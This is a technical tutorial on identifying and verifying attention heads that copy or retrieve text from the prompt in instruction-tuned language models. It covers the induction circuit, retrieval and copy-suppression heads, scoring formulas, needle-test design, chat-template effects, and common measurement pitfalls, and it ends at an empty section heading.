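# Finding and verifying attention heads that copy or retrieve text from the prompt in instruction-tuned language models

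## What attention heads do and what counts as copying

Attention heads are the parts of a transformer language model that move information from one position in a text to another. The transformer is the neural network design behind today's chat models, and each model has from just over a hundred to many thousands of heads. Some heads copy, meaning they take a word or fact from the prompt and make it more likely to appear in the answer.

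If a user pastes a company's annual report into a chat model and asks who runs the company, the model can answer from the report or from what training stored in its weights, which researchers call parametric recall. An answer from the weights may name a chief executive who left two years ago, yet look as confident as one from the report. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that drawing on the wrong source makes errors considerably more likely, especially when a misleading passage overrides knowledge in the weights, though many errors remain even when the source is right. Copying heads offer a way to look inside the model for evidence of which source it used, if researchers can find these heads and show that the model depends on them.

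### From tokens to logits

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, often of 50,000 entries or more. An embedding matrix turns each token of the prompt into a vector, which is the starting value of the residual stream at that token's position. The layers then run in order. Each layer has a set of attention heads that work in parallel, usually followed by a feed-forward network (an MLP) that processes each position separately. Each head and feed-forward network reads from the residual stream and adds a vector back into it. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the stream at the final position into logits, one number for each vocabulary entry. A softmax then exponentiates the logits and rescales them to sum to one, which gives the probabilities for the next token.

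Because every component adds its output to the residual stream, a single head's contribution can be examined separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) shows how. An attention layer is usually described as stacking the results of all its heads and multiplying the stack by one large matrix. Splitting that matrix into one block per head gives the same output as a sum of the heads' separate contributions. The paper analyzed tiny models with at most two layers and no feed-forward networks. Its method for isolating a head's contribution also works in large models, but its near-complete account of the whole network does not carry over.

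### What one head computes

At the position where the model is about to produce its next token, an attention head multiplies the stream by a query matrix to get a query vector $q$. It also multiplies the stream at each position $j$, up to and including the current one, by a key matrix to get a key vector $k_j$. The dot product of $q$ and $k_j$ measures how well the two match, and a softmax over these positions turns the dot products into attention weights $\alpha_j$, which are positive and sum to one.

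A third matrix, $W_V$, turns the stream at each position into a value vector $v_j$. Value vectors are short, often 64 or 128 numbers, where the stream in a large model can have thousands. An output matrix $W_O$ maps them back to the full width. What the head writes from position $j$ is therefore

$$o_j = \alpha_j W_O v_j$$

and its total output is the sum of the $o_j$. To see what this does for a candidate token $y$, take the dot product of $o_j$ with $u_y$, the row of the unembedding matrix that belongs to $y$. The result is the head's direct logit contribution from that position. It leaves out whatever later layers do with the write, and it ignores a normalisation step before the unembedding.

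The query and key weights form the QK circuit, which determines where the head attends. The value and output weights form the OV circuit, which determines what the head writes given where it attends. Elhage and colleagues justify treating the two separately with a thought experiment in which they run the model once, save all the attention weights, and run it again with those weights frozen. In an attention-only model, the logits of the second run are a linear function of the tokens, so only what the heads write is left to study.

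Two heads can look the same in a plot of attention weights but have opposite effects on the token they attend to. In an invented example, the prompt mentions a drawer, and at the last position both heads give the token "drawer" an attention weight of 0.5. The residual stream has two dimensions, and the unembedding rows are (1, 0) for "drawer" and (0, 1) for "kitchen". In the first head, $W_O v$ at the drawer position is (6, 0), so the head writes (3, 0). This adds 3 to the logit of "drawer" and multiplies its odds against "kitchen" by about twenty. In the second head, $W_O v$ is (−4, 2), so the head writes (−2, 1), which lowers the logit of "drawer" by 2 and raises that of "kitchen" by 1.

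In real models, two heads can attend to the same token and change its logit in opposite directions. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model with 12 heads per layer, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer number first, then head number) attend to "Mary" and raise its logit. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 also attend to the names but lower the logit of the name they attend to.

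### What counts as copying

In the simplest sense, a head copies if attending to a token raises that same token's logit. This effect can be calculated from the weights. The product of the embedding, OV and unembedding matrices is a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary, and each entry gives the effect of attending to one token on the logit of another. A copying head has large positive entries on the diagonal, where the two tokens are the same. Using a summary statistic based on the table's eigenvalues, Elhage and colleagues judged 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model to be copying to a significant degree.

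But they did not think they had found the right definition. A table can pass the eigenvalue test and still lower some tokens' own logits. They also saw heads in slightly larger models that copy in some meaningful sense without repeating a token. These heads carry over the gender, number or tense of a nearby word, which helps the model choose a pronoun or a verb form.

Later work on larger models turned this worry into an experimental result. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, separated heads that copy one token at a time from heads that copy whole words. Tokenizers split a rare word such as "waxwing" into several pieces. When Llama-2-7B is about to repeat such a word, its token-copying heads attend to the next piece, while its concept-copying heads attend to the word's last piece, where earlier layers have gathered the meaning of the whole. The top-ranked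 heads of the two kinds barely overlap. Without its concept-copying heads the model got worse at translating words and at giving synonyms, and it still copied verbatim. Without its token-copying heads it could no longer repeat nonsense. Asked to repeat an English sentence with 32 of those heads removed, it paraphrased: the phrase "not without pleasure" vanished and the rest came back in a different order. Llama-3-8B, under the same treatment, rewrote a Python loop as an equivalent one-line expression. (The separation was less clean in Pythia-6.9B, an older model with far less training data.)

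A claim that a head copies is incomplete without a description of what it copies. A test that uses random tokens will favour heads that repeat tokens verbatim and may miss heads that copy meaning.

### Why induction takes two layers

The best-understood copying mechanism handles the sequence A B … A, in which token A is followed by B and later occurs again. If the text is repeating, B comes next. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) describes this mechanism as a circuit of two heads in different layers.

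The earlier head is a previous-token head, which attends one step back at every position and writes the identity of the token it finds there. The residual stream at B's position then holds both "this is B" and "the token before this was A". The later head is the induction head. At the second A, its query matches keys that encode "the token before this was A", so it attends to B's position, and its OV circuit raises the logit of B. Elhage and colleagues call this arrangement K-composition, because the output of one head goes into the keys of another. The mechanism doesn't depend on what A and B are, so it works on sequences not seen in training.

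A one-layer model lacks the intermediate step. When first-layer heads compute their keys, the residual stream at B's position contains only B and its position in the text, so the key matches the query from the second A equally well whether the token before B was A or something else. The head could attend to the first A instead, but the value vector there contains no information about B. A one-layer model can still learn from training that certain tokens tend to follow certain others, and favour them if they have already appeared. This can look like induction. For example, some tokenizers store " Ralph" with its leading space as one token but split "Ralph" without the space into "R" and "alph". One-layer models learn to attend from "R" back to " Ralph" and predict "alph".

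Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved that the obstacle applies to one-layer transformers in general. For a one-layer transformer with $h$ heads, embedding dimension $m$ and $p$ bits of numerical precision to solve the task on all inputs of length $n$, the product $hmp$ must grow at least in proportion to $n$. A two-layer transformer can solve it with a constant number of heads, a constant embedding dimension and precision that grows only as $\log n$.

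The proof splits the input between two people, Alice and Bob. Alice has $k$ bits, and Bob wants one of them. They interleave the bits with Bob's markers so that a question mark stands just before the bit he wants, and they end the sequence with another question mark. A model that performs induction must then output that bit. In a one-layer model, each head's output is a ratio of sums over positions, so Alice can condense her share of the sums into a message of roughly $mp$ bits per head. Bob adds his own share and reads off the answer. But Alice's message must have at least $k$ bits for Bob to be able to recover any bit he chooses, so $hmp$ cannot be much smaller than $k$. The theorem describes how the required model size grows with input length, and it does not rule out a wide one-layer model performing induction on short inputs.

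### Four kinds of head

Olsson and colleagues define an induction head only by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head attends to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence, and its output raises the attended token's logit. A head can meet this definition through a mechanism other than the circuit above.

A retrieval head attends to the passage that holds the requested information and helps carry it into the answer. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced the term in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*. They looked for heads whose most-attended token is the same as the token the model is producing.

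A name-mover head attends from the end of a sentence to an earlier name and raises that name's logit. Wang and colleagues found the three listed above in GPT-2 small.

A copy-suppression head does the reverse. When earlier layers already predict a token that appears in the prompt, the head attends to that token and lowers its logit. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2023) gives the example of "All's fair in love and". The early layers predict "love" as the next word, and suppressing "love" makes "war" more likely.

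These labels describe what a head does on particular prompts. Head 10.7 was first reported as an oddity that worked against the right answer in sentences about Mary and John. McDougall and colleagues then studied it on ordinary web text and attributed 76.9% of its effect to copy suppression, which mostly helps the model. Induction heads are also part of the Mary-and-John circuit, where their output signals that a name has occurred twice. Labels may be even less stable when the prompt contradicts information stored in the model's weights. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes a finding by Li and colleagues that heads favouring the context and heads favouring memory can swap roles after a slight change in the degree of conflict.

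### Instruction-tuned models and shared keys

Most of the early work used base models, which have only learned to continue text. Developers make an instruction-tuned model by training a base model further on requests and good responses, laid out as a series of messages. The input is still one long string of tokens. A chat template, the fixed markup of roles and turns, shows where the user's message ends and the model's reply starts. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to the company's model library, describes two chat models built on the same Mistral-7B base with different markup, and warns that the wrong markup makes such models drastically worse. In many templates the last token before the answer is a piece of markup, so the queries that fetch the answer's first token come from that token.

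Many recent models also use grouped-query attention. In the original attention design, every head has its own queries, keys and values. *GQA* (Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues, 2023) divides the query heads into groups and gives each group one shared set of keys and values, so the model loads less data for each new token. With eight groups, a large T5 model took 0.28 seconds per sample instead of 1.51, and its average test score fell from 47.2 to 47.1. Heads in a group still have separate queries and output matrices, so they can attend to different places and write different things. But changing a shared key or value vector affects every head in the group.

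### Scores and interventions

Much of the evidence on retrieval comes from needle tests, in which the experimenter hides a short fact (the needle) in a long, irrelevant text (the haystack) and asks the model for it. In one test by Wu and colleagues, the needle was that eating a sandwich in Dolores Park is the best way to spend a sunny day in San Francisco. They chose needles that the model could not know from memory, so a correct answer had to come from the prompt.

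That version tests literal retrieval, since the question uses almost the same words as the needle and the answer repeats them. The NoLiMa benchmark removes this overlap. *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025) gives an example in which the needle states that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question asks which character has been to Dresden. The name is in the needle, but the model has to connect the opera house with the city to find it. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026) point out in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* that on such questions a head may attend to the landmark while writing the direction for "Yuki". A method that checks whether the attended token equals the output token would miss such a head.

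Any such method gives each head a score for how much it behaves like a copier on some set of prompts. The score doesn't establish whether the model depends on the head. Testing that requires an intervention, which means switching the head off or replacing its output with one from another run, and checking whether the answer changes.

High attention to a document is poor evidence that the document supplied the answer. Basu, Morariu and colleagues (2025), in *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering*, edited passages to show whether a model took its answer from the passage or from memory. For example, if a passage places the Space Needle in New York, a model that answers "New York" must be using the passage, because it learned in training that the Space Needle is in Seattle. They found a small set of heads whose attention reliably identifies the part of the passage an answer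 came from. But those heads also attended strongly to the answer in the passage when the model was answering from memory.

Interventions can also mislead. GPT-2 small has backup name-mover heads, which normally contribute little but start copying the name when an experimenter removes the regular name movers. So a model that still answers correctly without a head may well have been using that head before its removal.

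## Preparing an instruction-tuned model and its test prompts

A head's score depends on the test prompt as well as on the head. The markup around the text, where the experimenter measures attention, and which trials they keep can each change a head's ranking, so it helps to settle these choices before scoring any heads.

### With or without the chat template

The simplest way to test an instruction-tuned model is to skip its chat template and feed it raw text. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues, 2026) did this with four base models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and their instruction-tuned versions. Both versions of a model received the same kind of random token sequence, so any difference in scores had to come from the weights. The mean induction score, which measures how closely heads' attention matches that of an induction head, differed between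 the two versions by only 0.04 at most on a scale from 0 to 1.

Results on raw text are weak evidence about chats, because an instruction-tuned model may treat raw text as a document to continue, which is not how most people use it. Testing what a chat model does with a user's document therefore requires the chat template. Raw text is still needed to test what tuning changed, because the base model has had little or no training on the template's markup. Running the tuned model both ways takes little compute and shows whether a head's score depends on the template.

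The markup itself also attracts attention, although *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes role markers as structural delimiters with no meaning of their own. A head's attention weights must sum to one even when nothing in the prompt matches its query, and in trained models much of the leftover weight lands on a few uninformative tokens, called attention sinks. *BOS Summary* (2026) notes that the first token is often a sink. A survey, *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), adds strong delimiters, which are common in chat templates. *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports that one head in an image generator put 99.8% of its attention on five template tokens when the prompt was "An apple", though chat models may well behave differently.

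Attention sinks matter most for scores that count only the most-attended token. If a head gives the start-of-sequence token a weight of 0.6 and the needle 0.3, such a score gives the head zero, although 0.3 is a lot of attention for a few tokens out of thousands. The total attention on the needle is therefore also worth recording.

Leaving the start token out is no solution, since the leftover weight then has to land somewhere else. Olsson and colleagues omitted it from their copying test by mistake. They report that without it, some heads that match prefixes on real text get anomalously low scores on random sequences. The opposite mistake is also easy to make: the template already contains the start token, and the tokenizer then adds a second one. (Some model families have no start token at all.)

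### A passphrase prompt, position by position

Bayram (2026), in *Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, used a needle that is easy to generate and check: "The secret passphrase is" followed by five random letters and digits. Bayram inserted this sentence somewhere in text from public-domain books and asked, "What is the secret passphrase?" The example below shows how such a prompt might look inside a chat template. The positions are invented, and the example assumes a tokenizer that splits the code K7QX2 into single characters.

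| Positions | Contents |
|---|---|
| 0 | Start-of-sequence token |
| 1–4 | Markup that opens the user's message |
| 5–1,204 | Book text |
| 1,205–1,215 | Needle: "The secret passphrase is K7QX2." |
| 1,216–2,015 | Book text |
| 2,016–2,022 | Question: "What is the secret passphrase?" |
| 2,023–2,027 | Markup that closes the message and opens the reply |
| 2,028–2,038 | Reply: "The secret passphrase is K7QX2." |

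The code occupies positions 1,210–1,214 in the needle and 2,033–2,037 in the reply. A model predicts each token from the position before it, so the experimenter should measure attention at positions 2,032–2,036, the answer steps. At 2,027, the last position of the prompt, the model predicts the word "The". A detector that treats this as the answer position would score heads for retrieving "The", which isn't part of the code.

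The safer way to find the needle's tokens is to locate the sentence by its characters in the finished prompt, then look up which tokens cover them. Tokenizing the needle alone and searching for the result can fail because a tokenizer may split a word differently after a space or a line break. The question also needs marking because it repeats "secret passphrase", so a head that matches those words may attend to both the question and the needle.

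Another problem with this reply is that by position 2,032 the model has written "passphrase is", which also comes just before the code in the needle. An induction head can therefore produce the "K" by continuing the repeated phrase, and once "K" is in the reply, it can produce the "7" the same way. The test can't distinguish such a head from one that retrieves the code in response to the question.

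Starting the reply with a neutral phrase helps. Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, had models count short records scattered through long essays, such as "In the 2024 city score audit, Seoul received a score of 86." For the tests without reasoning, they applied the chat template and began the reply with "Total:". They also told the model to leave no space before the number, so the colon is the answer step in every trial. In the passphrase example, "Answer:" would occupy positions 2,028 and 2,029, and the answer steps would become 2,029–2,033. Induction can still help with the later characters, so only the first of these steps is free of repetition. The experimenter should also check that the model gives the same answer when it starts the reply itself.

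Gema and colleagues let the model generate freely for up to 50 tokens and marked a step as an answer step if it produced a correct token of the reference answer. This works despite preambles such as "Sure, the answer is", but a short or common token can match outside the answer.

The choice of steps can change which heads come out on top. Bayram compared a score taken at a single answer position with a score based on attention from all the answer's tokens back to the needle. For Qwen2.5-7B, only 22% of the heads on either list were on both, and for OLMo-2-7B 47%. (The two scores also measure attention differently, which may explain part of the disagreement.)

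### Models that reason before they answer

A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before its answer, and much of the retrieval happens while it writes them. In the counting task, erasing the records from the prompt after the reasoning trace was complete did not change the accuracy of the final count. Measuring attention only at the final answer would have missed the heads that retrieved the records.

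Shan and colleagues therefore looked for the steps inside the trace where the model was about to name the next record. Their parser first looked for the longest run of mentions numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, because models often restart a list or check it again. If there was none, it looked for a list with some other structure. If that also failed, it took the first mention of each city whose score followed within 96 characters. The parser needed this last step in 3 of 300 traces from Qwen3-8B and in none from Gemma-4-E4B. It chose mentions without using the true count or the model's final answer, since selecting mentions to match the true count could make a messy trace look orderly.

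The researchers needed more regular traces to score the heads. With Qwen, they required a number directly before the city's name and measured attention just after that number. Only 15 of the 20 passages used for selecting heads yielded such a step, so the scores cover only passages where Qwen happened to format its list this way. With Gemma, they measured attention at the end of the previous item, and 19 of 20 passages qualified. For this reason, they warn against comparing the size of scores between the two models.

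In two follow-up tasks, they separated the final answer from the reasoning trace at the trace's closing marker, which differs between the two models. All the remaining text had to match the requested format, so extra prose counted as an error. An unclosed reasoning section also counted as an error. Gemma's output failed to parse in 12 of 300 trials on one task and 16 of 300 on the other.

Some outputs fail because they reach the length limit. When Qwen3-32B had to find a single record in a 100,000-token passage, 12 of 30 outputs hit the limit of 4,096 tokens, and nine of those were repeating phrases. An experimenter who scores all cut-off outputs as wrong will mistake some endless repetition for failed retrieval.

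### Keeping the answer out of memory

A random passphrase is the cleanest way to rule out parametric recall. A passphrase of five characters, each a capital letter or digit, has about 60 million possible values, so neither memory nor luck is a realistic explanation for a correct answer. Guessing succeeds more often on other tasks. For example, a model that answers "3" to every counting question will be right a tenth of the time if the true counts are spread evenly from 1 to 10.

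One can check how often the model still answers the same question correctly without the needle. Deleting the needle shifts the position of every later token, so it is better to replace it with ordinary text of the same token length. Shan and colleagues made such replacements for their intervention experiments, and the same prompts would work here.

Real documents are harder to use because the model may have seen their facts in training. The experimenter can drop questions that the model answers correctly without the document, preferably after trying several phrasings, since a model may fail on one wording and succeed on another. Changing the fact in the document, as Basu and colleagues did with the Space Needle, is a stronger test because the answer in the document then differs from the one the model learned in training.

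Non-literal questions are designed to require some knowledge from memory. In the NoLiMa example about Yuki, the model must already know that the Semper Opera House is in Dresden, and only the name has to be unavailable from memory. It makes sense to ask the model separately where the opera house is, because a model that doesn't know will fail for reasons unrelated to retrieval.

### What the correctness filter leaves out

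If the model never produces the answer, there may be no answer step to score. Gema and colleagues, following Wu and colleagues, kept only trials with a ROUGE-1 recall above 0.5, so more than half of the reference answer's words had to appear in the output. This filter is lenient because a reply that lists five names passes if one of them is right. An exact match is easy to require for a passphrase and leaves less doubt.

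Keeping only the prompts a model answers correctly biases the sample towards easy ones. Without reasoning, neither of Shan and colleagues' two main models correctly answered any of the ten held-out prompts with ten records. One experiment that had to start from correct answers therefore used prompts with three records, and its result may not hold for longer lists.

Filtering on output format can also make the model's internals look more orderly than they are. Shan and colleagues trained a classifier to read the running count from Qwen3-8B's residual stream. It was 98% accurate on traces selected for being correct, complete and numbered in one format, but 59% accurate on the broader set. The two measurements used different layers and ranges of counts, so the filter may not explain the whole gap.

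A filtered sample also starts at 100% accuracy, so its accuracy can only fall. On counting prompts that the models had answered correctly, switching off random heads made 8.8% of Qwen's answers and 12.5% of Gemma's wrong, so a drop is hard to interpret without matched controls. If a fixed opening such as "Total:" sets the answer step, the experimenter can score heads on all trials, as Shan and colleagues did. Otherwise, the experimenter should report the pass rate for each prompt length and needle position.

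A task can also be so easy that the model passes every trial, and then the test can't show whether one head contributes a little. OLMo-2 found the passphrase every time in prompts of 4,096 tokens. Bayram disabled part of one head at a time, and accuracy stayed at 100% for all 30 heads tested.

### Separating selection from testing

Some heads will score high on a given set of prompts partly by chance, so the prompts used to select heads shouldn't also be used to test them. Gema and colleagues evaluated their heads on 800 trials they had not used for scoring. Shan and colleagues split their data by random seed, using 20 seeds for selection and holding out ten others. Each seed fixed an essay background and ten slots for records, and its prompts filled different numbers of those slots. Splitting by individual prompt would have put nearly identical passages in both the selection and held-out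 sets.

Even so, all their passages drew on the same 154 essays, 100 cities and one sentence pattern. Success on the held-out seeds shows the heads work for new arrangements of this material. It is weaker evidence that they work on a contract or an email thread. Testing that would require prompts with different wording and a different kind of source text.

### Using the same text for every model

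A 4,000-token prompt for one model may be 4,500 tokens for another, because their tokenizers split text differently. If the experimenter cuts the text to a fixed number of tokens for each model, the models receive different passages, and this may account for any difference found between their heads.

Bayram's paired-seed protocol avoids this by fixing the book text, the needle and its position before any tokenization. It then keeps only the samples whose token counts fit every model's limits, and repeats the procedure with three seeds. This leaves fewer samples, and each additional model can reduce the number further. Shan and colleagues measured length with a single tokenizer, Qwen3-8B's, and gave every model the resulting passages. They lost no samples this way, but a "10,000-token" passage has exactly that length only for models that share the tokenizer.

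Neither method makes the inputs identical across models. Each model still has its own template, and a five-character code may be two tokens for one model and five for another, which changes the number of steps needed to generate the answer.

### Getting at the attention weights

Fast attention kernels, the routines that compute attention on a graphics card, usually don't return the attention weights, because they work through the prompt in blocks and never store the full table of weights. For a model with 32 layers of 32 heads and a prompt of 8,192 tokens, that table would have about 69 billion entries and take up 137 gigabytes at two bytes each. But scoring needs only the rows for the answer steps, and the rows for one step take about 17 megabytes across all heads. The experimenter can process the prompt with the fast kernel, keep the keys, and compute the weights separately for those few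 steps.

Serving software can also restrict access to a model's internals. Gema and colleagues used vLLM, a library for running models efficiently, but its generation loop did not expose the queries of individual heads. They still loaded the models with vLLM but wrote their own generation loop, which handles only one request at a time.

In a sliding-window layer, each head attends only to the most recent tokens, so it gives no attention to a distant needle. Shan and colleagues scored only the 56 heads in Gemma-4-E4B's global-attention layers, but all 1,152 heads in Qwen3-8B. The top six heads in Gemma are therefore more than a tenth of the candidates, while the top 32 in Qwen are less than 3%. A sliding-window head could still contribute by passing on a fact that a global-attention head has already copied to a nearby token.

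Bayram found little sign that heads sharing keys under grouped-query attention all score high together. In Qwen2.5-7B, where seven query heads share each set of keys and values, groups with at least one retrieval head had 2.1 retrieval heads on average, and all seven heads qualified in only 3.7% of these groups. To compute scores that use the value vectors, the software must match each query head to its group's values and then apply that head's own output weights.

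Gemma-4-E4B also shares keys and values between layers. Its global-attention layers after layer 24 reuse keys and values computed earlier, and many of the high-scoring heads are in layers 30 to 36. Editing the residual stream at the needle's position in layer 28 would therefore not change the keys and values those heads read at that position.

Many experimenters use 8-bit weights because memory is limited. Rounding the weights could affect a score based on the most-attended token, because a tiny change can alter which token ranks first when two are nearly tied. Bayram compared 8-bit and 16-bit versions of OLMo-2-7B on prompts of 2,048 tokens and found that 86 of the 91 heads selected in either version were selected in both. This suggests that rounding has little effect on which heads are selected in this model, but Bayram didn't repeat the comparison on the other models.

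Papers number heads differently. Wang and colleagues count layers and heads from zero, while Shan and colleagues count from one. Anyone who copies a list of heads numbered one way into software that numbers them the other way will switch off the wrong heads without getting an error.

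## Finding induction heads with repeated random tokens

In the usual test for induction heads, the experimenter gives the model a string of random tokens, repeats the string, and records what every head does during the repeat. The test needs no document or question. The input can be about a hundred tokens long, so the full table of attention weights fits easily in memory.

### Matching and copying

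Olsson and colleagues define an induction head as one that does both prefix matching (attending to the token that came next in the earlier copy) and copying (raising the attended token's logit). A head can do one without the other. Heads vary continuously on both measures, but the researchers saw a clear subset that did far better than chance.

Using random tokens avoids mistaking other attention patterns for induction. In ordinary English, a head at the end of "the cat sat on the" may attend to an earlier "mat" only because "mat" is a plausible next word. In a random string, no token is a more plausible next token than any other, so the model can predict what comes next only from the earlier copy.

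Researchers choose their random tokens in different ways. Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*, excluded the 4% most common and 4% least common tokens to limit the influence of text the model had memorised. Ji-An, Benna and colleagues (2024), in *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory*, used the 100 most common English tokens that begin with a space. Feucht and colleagues shuffled the tokens of real documents, because a vocabulary contains some tokens that rarely appeared in training and that the model may handle oddly.

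Scores can also come out too low if a token occurs twice within one copy. If B follows the first A and F follows the second, a head that matches only one token of context has two valid places to attend to, but the score may count only one of them. Bansal and colleagues avoided this by drawing tokens without replacement. *The Readout Shortcut* (2026), a study of arithmetic in small models, restricted its 50-token strings to digits, operators and common mathematical tokens, which makes such repeats more likely.

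In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of a second induction mechanism, in which an earlier head finds the previous occurrence of the current token and copies its position, and the induction head then attends one step after that position. The test can't distinguish this mechanism from the previous-token circuit. Many induction heads match several preceding tokens instead of one. In a comment published with the paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research described replacing an induction head's attention in a two-layer model with a rule that attends to the first token and to exact one-token matches. The rule recovered about 65% of the loss in prediction quality caused by removing the head, and adding two-token matches recovered another 10%.

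### Scoring the match

For a string of $N$ tokens repeated once, Bajaj and colleagues define the prefix-matching score (they call it the induction score) as

$$I = \frac{a_{N+1,\,2} + a_{N+2,\,3} + \dots + a_{2N-1,\,N}}{N-1}$$

where $a_{i,j}$ is the attention weight from position $i$ to position $j$. With the sequence A B C D A B C D, $N$ is 4 and the sum has three terms. The attention weights below are invented.

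| Position | Token | Where an induction head attends | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | A | B at position 2 | 0.9 |
| 6 | B | C at position 3 | 0.6 |
| 7 | C | D at position 4 | 0.6 |

The weights add up to 2.1, so the score is 0.7. The formula skips position 8 because the token after the first D is the A at position 5, which belongs to the second copy.

The target is always $N-1$ positions back. A start token shifts every position by one but leaves this distance unchanged. An induction head therefore shows up as a diagonal stripe in a plot of the attention weights. Ji-An and colleagues found a clear stripe in head 5.1 of GPT-2 small, which attended mostly to the start token during the first copy and switched to the target tokens during the second.

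A head's score is hard to interpret without knowing what score to expect by chance. A head that spreads its attention evenly gives each token a weight of $1/i$ at position $i$. On the four-token example, that head scores (1/5 + 1/6 + 1/7)/3, or 0.17. Bajaj and colleagues used strings of 1,000 tokens, on which the same head would score about 0.0007, the average of $1/i$ from 1,001 to 1,999. A score of 0.17 on those strings would therefore be nearly 250 times the chance level.

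It is easy to measure attention to the wrong token when reimplementing the score from the original paper. Since a correction in September 2022, Olsson and colleagues have described the score as attention to the tokens that *preceded* the current token in earlier repeats. Read literally, this means that a head at the second B should attend to A. But their definition also says that the head attends to the token that induction would suggest comes next, which is C, and later papers measure attention to C.

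With more than two copies, a token can have several valid targets, and the score depends on how they are combined. Olsson and colleagues repeated 25 tokens four times, so each token in the fourth copy has three targets. Bansal and colleagues' pseudo-code adds up the attention on all of a token's targets, so a perfect head scores 1. Averaging over the individual targets would cap the score at about 0.5, because each token has six targets in total (one in the second copy, two in the third and three in the fourth) and the head has only three units of attention to divide among them, one per copy. Olsson and colleagues report a head with a score of 0.94, so they presumably added up the attention too.

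Ji-An and colleagues' formula divides the attention on correct targets by all the attention in the prompt, including attention from the first copy, where there is nothing to match. A head that matches perfectly throughout the second copy therefore scores only about 0.5 unless the experimenter excludes the first copy. A cut-off of 0.3 from one paper can't be applied to another without checking that both calculate the score the same way.

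### Scoring the copy

The copying score starts from the head's direct logit contribution, which is the attention-weighted sum of the value vectors multiplied by the output matrix and then by the unembedding matrix. This gives one number for each token in the vocabulary. The mean is then subtracted to centre the numbers on zero. Otherwise, a head that added 5 to every logit would seem to promote every token, although it would leave the probabilities unchanged. The centred number for the attended token measures how much the head promotes it.

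Suppose the vocabulary consists of A, B, C and D, and a head gives B an attention weight of 0.6 and D a weight of 0.4. After the two multiplications, the value vector at B adds 10 to the logit of B and nothing to the others, and the one at D does the same for D. The head then contributes 6 to B, 4 to D and 0 to A and C. The mean contribution is 2.5, so the centred contributions are 3.5 for B, 1.5 for D and −2.5 for A and C, which means the head raises the logit of B by 3.5 relative to the average token.

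To compare heads whose outputs differ in size, Olsson and colleagues turn this into a ratio. They set negative contributions to zero, then divide the attended token's contribution by the total for all tokens in the sample. In the example, B gets 3.5 out of 5, or 0.7. The ratio is below 1 even though this head copies everything it attends to, because it divides its attention. They then rescale the ratio to run from −1 to 1. They give the range before rescaling as 0 to 0.5, but a ratio computed this way would run from 0 to 1, so a reimplementation should check that a pure copier scores 1.

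They compute this score on 25 random tokens *without* a repeat, so it measures whether a head copies whatever it attends to, which many heads do without being induction heads. Ji-An and colleagues instead computed their copying score from the eigenvalues of the head's weights, without running any text through the model. Olsson and colleagues found that the two approaches correlate well in small attention-only models.

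A head with a low copying score may still contribute to copying. Olsson and colleagues describe one head in a 13-billion-parameter model that helps translate between English, French and German. It scored 0.85 for prefix matching and 0.20 for copying, while a head that repeats text literally scored 0.75 and 0.89. They suspect that later layers process the translation head's output further. The copying score would miss this because it measures only a head's direct contribution.

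### How many heads score high

Few heads have high prefix-matching scores. In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) scored all 1,024 heads of Llama-3-8B, a base model, on five sequences of 50 random tokens repeated four times. About 3% of the heads, or roughly 30, scored 0.3 or more, and the highest scores reached 0.98.

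In OPT-66B, a 2022 base model with 4,608 heads, Bansal and colleagues found a small set of heads with high prefix-matching scores, a larger set with high copying scores, and only a few with both. They also removed heads in order of importance to 14 language tasks, starting with the least important. Removing the first 20% preserved most of the model's total prefix-matching score, but the total copying score fell steadily from the start, so even heads that hardly matter for these tasks can copy.

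Bajaj and colleagues' scores look much higher. Their mean over all heads was 0.34 for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and 0.54 for Mistral-7B. In Llama-3-8B, 97% of heads score below 0.3 and none exceeds 0.98, so the mean can't be higher than about 0.32 and is probably far lower. The two Llama models are different releases, but they are similar enough that this gap is hard to believe, and its cause is unclear. Until someone explains it, the small difference Bajaj and colleagues found between base and instruction-tuned models is weaker evidence than it seems. Their ranking of heads may still be useful, since a ranking doesn't depend on the scale.

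The definition does not set a cut-off between induction heads and other heads. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) combines three rules to set one. It sorts the heads by prefix-matching score and finds the elbow, the point where the curve bends most sharply. It cuts there or at a score of 0.1, whichever keeps fewer heads, but never drops a head that scores above 0.3. This procedure is at least explicit, and the study applies it both before and after fine-tuning. A change in the number of induction heads may still reflect a few heads whose scores moved slightly across a cut-off.

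Researchers can draw conclusions from such counts. In *Copy-Paste Language Models*, Godey and Artzi (2026) added a component to language models that points at an earlier token and copies it. They found that the modified models relied on fewer induction heads and interpreted this as a sign that the new component had taken over part of those heads' function. Publishing the full distribution of scores would let readers check whether a conclusion like this depends on the cut-off.

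### Can prefix matching stand alone?

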